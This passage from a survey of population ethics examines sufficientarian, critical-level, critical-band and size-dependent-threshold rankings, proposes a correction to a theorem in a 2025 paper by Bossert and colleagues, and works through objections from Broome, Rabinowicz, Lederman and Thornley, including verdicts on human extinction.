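With θ = 0, a million people at 50 plus one person at −0.1 rank below a million people at 1. The first outcome has a shortfall and the second has none, so the comparison ends at the first step. Changing α or raising the million from 50 to 5,000 would not alter the ranking. More generally, a million excellent lives plus one life just below neutral rank below any population of lives barely above neutral. Anyone who rejects the repugnant conclusion is likely to reject this too, although it does not meet Theorem 4's definition of that conclusion, because one life in the better-off population is bad.

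The threshold θ also has to be oddly low. Theorem 4 requires that a life barely above neutral count as having enough, but such a life could easily leave unmet the fundamental needs that Bossert and colleagues associate with θ. Raising θ to a more natural level brings back the sadistic conclusion.

Critics of sufficientarianism have long objected to the sacrifices it can require. Cato (2024), in *Sufficientarianism and incommensurability*, illustrates the objection with a threshold of 10 and two people with well-being levels of 9 and 10,000. If both move to 11, one person gains 2 and the other loses 9,989. This is an improvement under both the headcount and the two-step ranking because it removes the only shortfall.

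A second complaint is the lack of continuity. In the example with a million people at 50, raising the last person from −0.1 to 0 moves the outcome from worse than a million people at 1 to far better (for α = 2, say). Cato and Chung, in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, connect continuity with Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike. Lives at −0.1 and 0 are very much alike. Bossert had called continuity a technical requirement in the work on infinite futures, but its absence here has clear ethical consequences.

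The main argument for absolute priority comes from Crisp. *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) takes it up. The argument starts from a weakness of prioritarianism, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is but gives no one absolute priority. If enough well-off people each gain a little, prioritarianism allows a badly-off person to lose a lot. If well-being is weighted by its square root, for instance, raising 21 people from 100 to 101 justifies lowering one person from 4 to 1. Giving absolute priority to people below a threshold between 4 and 100 blocks this trade, however many people would gain.

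This is a good reason not to let small gains to others outweigh the interests of people far below the threshold, but a much weaker reason to let a shortfall of 0.1 outweigh everything that happens to a million people.

Bossert and colleagues also appeal to experiments in which Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked people to choose between principles of distribution. Maximizing the total subject to a guaranteed floor was more popular than either pure utilitarianism or maximin. The two-step ranking leads to much the same choice when the population is fixed and there are enough resources for everyone to reach θ. Unlike the floor rule, it also applies when resources are insufficient. But support for a floor that everyone can reach is little evidence of how much people would sacrifice to remove the last small shortfall.

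Cato instead proposes replacing the single threshold with an interval, say from 10 to 50. One outcome is better than another only if it has fewer people below the threshold for every threshold in the interval. Moving two people from 9 and 10,000 to 11 each is no longer an improvement, because the original outcome has fewer people below the thresholds above 11. Neither outcome is better, and they are not equally good. The interval rules out huge sacrifices for tiny gains, but not for moderate ones. Moving both people to 51 is still an improvement, even though one gains 42 and the other loses 9,949.

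### Adding risk

The 2025 paper, which Bossert, Cato and Kamaga wrote with the legal scholar Matthew Adler, extends absolute priority to risky choices with a fixed population. Its approach is ex post, meaning that it evaluates how well off people end up in each possible state of the world, not what each could expect beforehand. It compares options first by their probability-weighted total of shortfalls, and uses gains above the threshold only to break ties.

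Under this rule, even a remote possibility that someone falls below θ can determine the ranking. Suppose θ is 10. One policy puts everyone at 10 for certain. Another puts everyone at 100 with 99% probability and at 9 with 1% probability. The second policy gives everyone an expected utility of 99.09, but it has an expected shortfall and the first has none, so the first is better. The ranking would be the same if the probability of ending up at 9 were one in a billion. Adler and colleagues present this sensitivity to even improbable shortfalls as a distinctive feature of the approach.

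They also prove that no ranking can satisfy both absolute priority and a modest version of the Pareto principle. In the example, everyone faces the same risk and everyone has a higher expected utility under the second policy, so the principle implies that the second policy is better. Ex post prioritarianism also violates the principle, so this result does not favour it over sufficientarianism.

Expected utility theory assigns each outcome a number and ranks risky options by the probability-weighted average of these numbers. Adler and colleagues prove that no ranking with absolute priority can take this form if it also satisfies strong Pareto for riskless outcomes. Suppose one person's utility is between 9 and 10, and the others are all at 11 or all at 12. For each level of the first person's utility, the outcome with the others at 12 must have a higher number than the one with the others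 at 11, which leaves an interval between the two numbers. Absolute priority requires that the intervals for different levels never overlap. But there are uncountably many levels between 9 and 10, and only countably many separate intervals fit on the number line, because each must contain a different rational number.

Prioritarianism does not have this problem. A sufficientarian can keep expected utility by counting only shortfalls below the threshold, a view known as upper-limit sufficientarianism. This view violates strong Pareto, since it ranks a world with everyone at 100 no better than one with everyone at 10.

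The paper leaves uncertainty about the size of future populations to later work, but its results suggest that the critical level would matter little under such uncertainty. Almost any large-scale policy changes the chance that someone will fall below θ. Two policies will hardly ever have exactly the same expected shortfall, so the second step, the only one that uses α, will hardly ever decide between them.

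## Rankings that leave some populations unranked, from 2025

The critical-level and sufficientarian formulas can compare any two finite populations. Anyone who doubts, as Thornley does, that all populations are comparable needs a principle that leaves some pairs unranked. Bossert has helped to develop two classes of such principles, one in the 1990s and a broader one in March 2025. Both rank populations of the same size by total utility, so they leave a pair unranked only when the two populations differ in size.

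### From a critical level to a critical band

The older class began as a reply to the philosopher John Broome, who objected in 1992 that a single critical level is hard to identify and justify. Blackorby and Donaldson answered that an interval of levels could replace it. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996) formalized this idea in *Quasi-orderings and population ethics*, building also on a suggestion of Parfit's. They later called the result critical-band utilitarianism, a name they took from Broome.

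The rule applies the critical-level formula at every level in the band. For populations of different sizes, one outcome is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good at every level. If the band runs from −1 to 5, adding ten people at a utility of 4 lowers the value by 10 at a critical level of 5 but raises it by 50 at a level of −1, so the outcomes are unranked. At every level in the band, adding people at 6 raises the value and adding them at −2 lowers it.

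Many philosophers discuss a similar principle, critical-range utilitarianism, under which an outcome must be strictly better at every critical level in the interval to count as better. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) show that the two principles coincide only if the interval excludes both its endpoints. If the interval includes its upper endpoint, say 5, adding someone at exactly 5 is an improvement under critical-band utilitarianism but leaves the outcomes unranked under critical-range utilitarianism. The principles differ only in such boundary cases.

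### A margin that depends on population size

The 2025 working paper by Bossert and colleagues goes back to a single critical level α but requires a margin of victory. Let V(u) be the critical-level value of outcome u, the sum of (u_i − α), and let k be the difference in population size between u and v. Then u is at least as good as v if

V(u) − V(v) ≥ h(k).

The threshold function h gives the required margin, which is zero when k is zero. If neither outcome leads by enough, they are unranked. (The general definition also allows a strict inequality for some values of k.)

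Transitivity restricts h. If u leads v by exactly the required margin, and v leads w by exactly the required margin, then u leads w by the sum of the two margins, which must be enough to rank u above w. So h(k + k′) cannot exceed h(k) + h(k′), and the required margin cannot keep growing faster than in proportion to k.

The paper singles out two kinds of threshold. A proportional threshold, h(k) = βk, is equivalent to a critical band from α − β to α + β, because a larger population leads by βk exactly when subtracting a further β per person from both populations' totals would make them equal. A constant threshold is h(k) = δ for every k above zero, a kind that Bossert and colleagues believe nobody had examined before.

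With α = 2 and β = δ = 3, adding ten people at utility 4 raises the value by 20, which is an improvement under the constant threshold of 3 but leaves the outcomes unranked under the proportional threshold of 30. More generally, adding k people, all at the same utility, leaves the outcomes unranked if that utility is within h(k)/k of α. Under the proportional threshold, this range is always −1 to 5. Under the constant threshold, it is −1 to 5 for one person, 1.7 to 2.3 for ten, and 1.997 to 2.003 for a thousand.

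Two axioms separate these kinds of threshold, and each kind violates one of them, with odd results. Replication invariance requires that copying both populations the same number of times not change their ranking. A constant threshold violates it. If α is 2 and the threshold is 3, adding one person at 4 to one person at 10 gains only 2, which is too little to count as an improvement. Doubling both populations doubles the gain to 4, and the larger population becomes better. Critical-set midpoint consistency requires that adding someone at α to the larger population not change the ranking. A proportional threshold of 3 per added person violates it. Adding one person at 5 gains 3 and is an improvement, but adding a second person at 2 gains nothing more and raises the required margin to 6, so the improvement disappears.

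Bossert and colleagues give two reasons for requiring a margin. People in one population may have no counterparts in the other, which makes direct comparison difficult. And in some models of individual choice, people cannot distinguish options that are very close in value. The first reason fits the rule poorly, since h depends only on the difference in population size. The rule ranks two populations of ten billion with nobody in common, however small the difference in value between them. Yet it applies the threshold when one person is added to an existing population, even though everyone else has a counterpart.

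### The three tests and a correction

Bossert and colleagues work out which thresholds pass the three standard tests. A principle in their class satisfies mere addition if and only if h(k) ≥ αk for every k, and it avoids the sadistic conclusion if and only if h(k) ≥ |α|k for every k. When α is positive, each added life barely above neutral lowers the value by almost α, so to satisfy mere addition the margin must be at least as large as the total loss. A constant margin becomes too small once enough people are added. For example, with α = 2 and δ = 3, adding two people at 0.1 lowers the value by 3.8, which exceeds the margin and makes the outcome worse.

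The paper's Theorem 5 gives a condition for avoiding the repugnant conclusion, which is that either α is positive, or α is zero or negative and h(k) > −αk for every k. This condition is too weak. If α = 0 and δ = 5, the margin h(k) is always 5, so the condition holds. But 151 people at 0.1 have a total utility of 15.1, which exceeds the utility of one person at 10 by 5.1. This is more than the margin, so the 151 people are ranked as better. The same works for any numbers, since more than (nξ + δ)/ε people at a tiny utility ε outrank n people at a high utility ξ, and so the repugnant conclusion follows.

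The slip seems to be in the last step of the proof. When α is not positive, avoiding the repugnant conclusion requires h(k)/k to exceed −α by at least some fixed amount. The printed condition requires only that h(k)/k exceed −α for each k, so h(k)/k can still get arbitrarily close to −α. In the example, h(k)/k is 5, then 2.5, then about 1.7, and it approaches zero. The paper cites a 1923 result by the mathematician Michael Fekete, which implies that h(k)/k always approaches its greatest lower bound. The correct condition is therefore that the limit of h(k)/k exceed −α. A positive α always meets this condition because the limit is never negative. The correction follows from the paper's definitions, but the March 2025 version does not contain it.

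The correction matters most for the new class. As printed, the results imply that a constant threshold passes all three tests when α = 0 and δ is positive, but under the corrected condition no constant threshold passes all three.

| Principle | Avoids repugnant conclusion | Avoids sadistic conclusion | Satisfies mere addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2, β = 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| α = 2, β = 1 | Yes | No | No |
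| α = 2, δ = 3 | Yes | No | No |
| α = 0, δ = 5 | No (yes as printed) | Yes | Yes |

The principle in the first row seems to escape the impossibility theorems, partly because it leaves some populations unranked. Compare ten billion people at 100 with a trillion people at 1. The first population leads by 1.98 trillion, but the difference in size is 990 billion, so the required margin is 2.97 trillion and the two are unranked. More generally, any threshold large enough to satisfy mere addition prevents a smaller population from ranking above a larger one with a higher total. People who object to the repugnant conclusion usually think that the population with excellent lives is better, but no principle in the class that satisfies mere addition can rank it higher in general.

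The lack of a ranking is harder to accept when lives are bad. Ten billion people at −100 score only 20 billion below a trillion people at 1, far less than the required margin, so these populations are also unranked, although everyone in the first has a terrible life and everyone in the second has a life worth living. With β = 3, even adding people at −0.5 to an existing population does not make it worse. Lowering β to 2 removes this last problem, because the band then runs from 0 to 4 and adding lives below neutral always counts as worse. The ranking still passes all three tests, which makes a band that starts at neutral more attractive than a wider one.

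### Neutrality that swallows other values

Broome's best-known objection is that when adding a person leaves outcomes unranked, the lack of ranking spreads to other comparisons. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, starts from the common intuition that, over a wide range of utilities, adding a person is neither good nor bad. The outcomes with and without the person must then be unranked, because they cannot be equally good across the whole range. If adding someone at 3 and adding someone at 4 were both as good as adding nobody, they would be as good as each other, but a life at 4 is better.

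But an unranked addition can then cancel a definite harm. With α = 2 and β = 3, suppose a policy adds 1,000 people at 4 and costs existing people 4,999 units of utility. The added people contribute 2,000, so the value falls by 2,999. The outcome would be worse only if the value fell by at least 3,000, so the policy does not make it worse. Broome argues that a bad change plus a neutral change should be bad overall, and he calls neutrality that violates this principle "greedy".

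Broome's main application is global warming, which he expected to kill tens of millions of people. It will also change how many people ever live, through migration and the loss of the victims' would-be descendants. These changes persist for generations, so they are probably large, and larger changes can neutralize more harm. Broome concluded that global warming is probably not bad on the neutral-range view. He found this absurd and gave up the neutral range.

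Rabinowicz (2009) gives the main reply in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, which separates two meanings of "neutral". A neutral change might leave the value of the world exactly as it was, and then it could not offset anything. Or it might merely make the world neither better nor worse, which would allow it to offset a harm. Rabinowicz defends only the second meaning. This removes the inconsistency, but the view's verdict on global warming is no easier to believe.

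Rabinowicz has a stronger objection to Broome's own theory, which has a single critical level whose exact position is vague. If the level is 1, two people at 30 and 40 have a value of 68 and 102 people at 3 have a value of 204, so the larger population is better. If the level is 3, the values are 64 and 0, so the smaller one is better. If both levels are admissible, it is indeterminate which population is better, so vagueness neutralizes harms just as a band does. Broome accepts this, but replies that vagueness was never supposed to be a form of neutrality.

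Broome also asks why a mere addition should produce incomparability when it involves no clash between different values, such as family and country. Rabinowicz answers with a theory of value on which one outcome is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it. If it is permissible to prefer the world with an extra person and permissible to prefer the world without, neither is better.

A constant threshold nearly avoids the greediness objection. With δ = 3, adding the 1,000 people is an improvement if existing people lose up to 1,997 units, and makes things worse if they lose 2,003 or more. Only the narrow range between these losses is unranked. But the corrected conditions imply that any threshold passing all three tests must grow at least in proportion to the difference in population size, so any ranking in this class that passes them is open to the greediness objection.

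### Incomplete rankings and risk

Recent work on risk challenges both kinds of threshold. In *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024) allow the ranking of gambles to be incomplete. They count one gamble as at least as good as another if its expected value is at least as high on every value function in a set. Under their Personal Good axiom, if everyone has the same chance of existing under two gambles, and some people have better prospects under the first while everyone else has the same prospects, then the first gamble is better.

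Combined with some basic axioms and complete rankings for fixed populations, this leaves only principles based on a set of critical levels, such as critical bands. The assumptions also imply replication invariance. Constant thresholds violate it, so Lederman and colleagues' result excludes them, although they wrote before the 2025 paper and do not discuss constant thresholds.

Their second result is also a problem for critical bands. It adds Negative Dominance, the axiom that one gamble is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is at least as good as some possible outcome of the second. Suppose Ann will live at 4 whatever happens. Under the first gamble, Bob and Cleo live at 4.1 if a coin lands heads, and neither lives if it lands tails. Under the second, Bob lives at 4 on heads and Cleo lives at 4 on tails.

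Bob and Cleo each have a 50% chance of existing under either gamble, and their prospects are better under the first, so Personal Good ranks it higher. But the first gamble produces either three people or one, while the second always produces two. With α = 2 and β = 3, the three-person outcome leads by only 2.2 and the one-person outcome trails by 2. Neither is at least as good as a two-person outcome, so Negative Dominance implies that the first gamble is not better.

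Lederman and colleagues prove that adding this axiom shrinks the band to a single critical level. The result is the complete ranking that Blackorby and Donaldson proposed in 1984, possibly with transformed utilities, now applied to expected values. In a companion paper, *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use similar principles to argue against many other forms of incompleteness.

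A defender of bands can reject Negative Dominance or Personal Good, or deny that judgments about gambles reveal how to rank outcomes. Rejecting Negative Dominance has some independent support. In separate work on choice under uncertainty, Lederman shows that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, the axiom conflicts with Independence, the standard requirement that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble not change their ranking. Anyone who already accepts incomparability on other grounds therefore has a reason to doubt Negative Dominance, so the argument against bands is more persuasive to someone who had no firm view about completeness.

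Rankings may also be incomplete in more cases than Bossert and his co-authors allow. *Pareto for the People* (Lederman 2025) presents an argument, developed with Jeremy Goodman, that some possible situations are incomparable even if individual well-being is fully comparable. The argument does not rely on populations of different sizes, whereas critical bands and the 2025 thresholds rank every pair of same-sized populations.

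### Extinction and the long future

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most. Its usual example is human extinction, which would prevent all later lives. The 2025 paper, which Bossert and colleagues published through the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, does not discuss extinction, so the verdicts below are inferences from the formulas.

Suppose that either nobody lives after the present people or ten billion people do, and that present people's lives go equally well in both cases. Let α = 2, β = δ = 3, and the sufficiency threshold θ = 0, the value that avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions.

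| Principle | Later people all at 4 | Later people all at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Better than extinction | Better than extinction |
| Fixed critical level | Better than extinction | Worse than extinction |
| Constant threshold | Better than extinction | Worse than extinction |
| Proportional threshold | Unranked | Unranked |
| Sufficiency ranking | Better than extinction | Worse than extinction |

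For a fixed critical level, *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) expresses value as average utility minus the critical level, multiplied by population size. The average determines whether a future is good or bad, and the future's length determines how good or bad it is. Extinction therefore still matters under a positive critical level, but a long, mediocre future counts as a very large loss. The constant threshold leads to the same verdicts because three units are negligible compared with billions of lives.

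Under the proportional threshold, survival is better than extinction if later people average at least 5, and worse if they average −1 or less. Anything between is unranked, however long the future lasts. Greediness prevents such a view from setting the far future aside and deciding by the interests of people alive now, though someone might adopt it for that purpose. If eight billion present people also each lost one unit from extinction, survival with ten billion later people at 4 would lead by 28 billion, still short of the required 30 billion. With a trillion later people at 4, each present person would have to lose 125 units from extinction before survival counted as better.

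This problem does not arise when the number of future people is fixed and their lives improve. Raising the wellbeing of ten billion people from 4 to 5 is better under every principle in the table. Under the proportional threshold, it remains better even if the future population also shrinks by up to a sixth.

The sufficiency ranking has the most extreme implication. If one of the ten billion later people has a life below neutral, the future is worse than extinction, even if everyone else is at 4,000. Almost any long future would contain such a life. This result depends heavily on the assumption about present people, since an extinction that pushed many of them below θ could produce the larger total shortfall.

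Thornley, in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, argues that we should move away from critical levels and ranges and towards total utilitarianism, and that this gives us more reason to prevent premature extinction. The argument depends on what counts as one life. In the paper's example, Emile has a utility of 5 before a machine replaces some of his cells and memories with those of a different possible person. The resulting person gains a further 4. With a critical level of 4, the outcome is worth 9 − 4 = 5 if this is all one life, but (5 − 4) + (4 − 4) = 1 if it is two. If there is a sharp boundary between one life and two, replacing a few more cells can move the outcome from better than a single life at 8 to worse than a single life at 6. Total utilitarianism values the outcome at 9 in both cases.

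A defender could subtract the critical level gradually as the connection between the two stages weakens, though Thornley has further objections to that. The practical conclusion also depends on how well future people will live. If they will have a welfare level of 4, moving from a critical level of 2 to total utilitarianism raises the value of ten billion later lives from 20 billion to 40 billion, but survival is better under both views. If their welfare level will be 1, the move changes the value of those lives from a loss of 10 billion to a gain of 10 billion.
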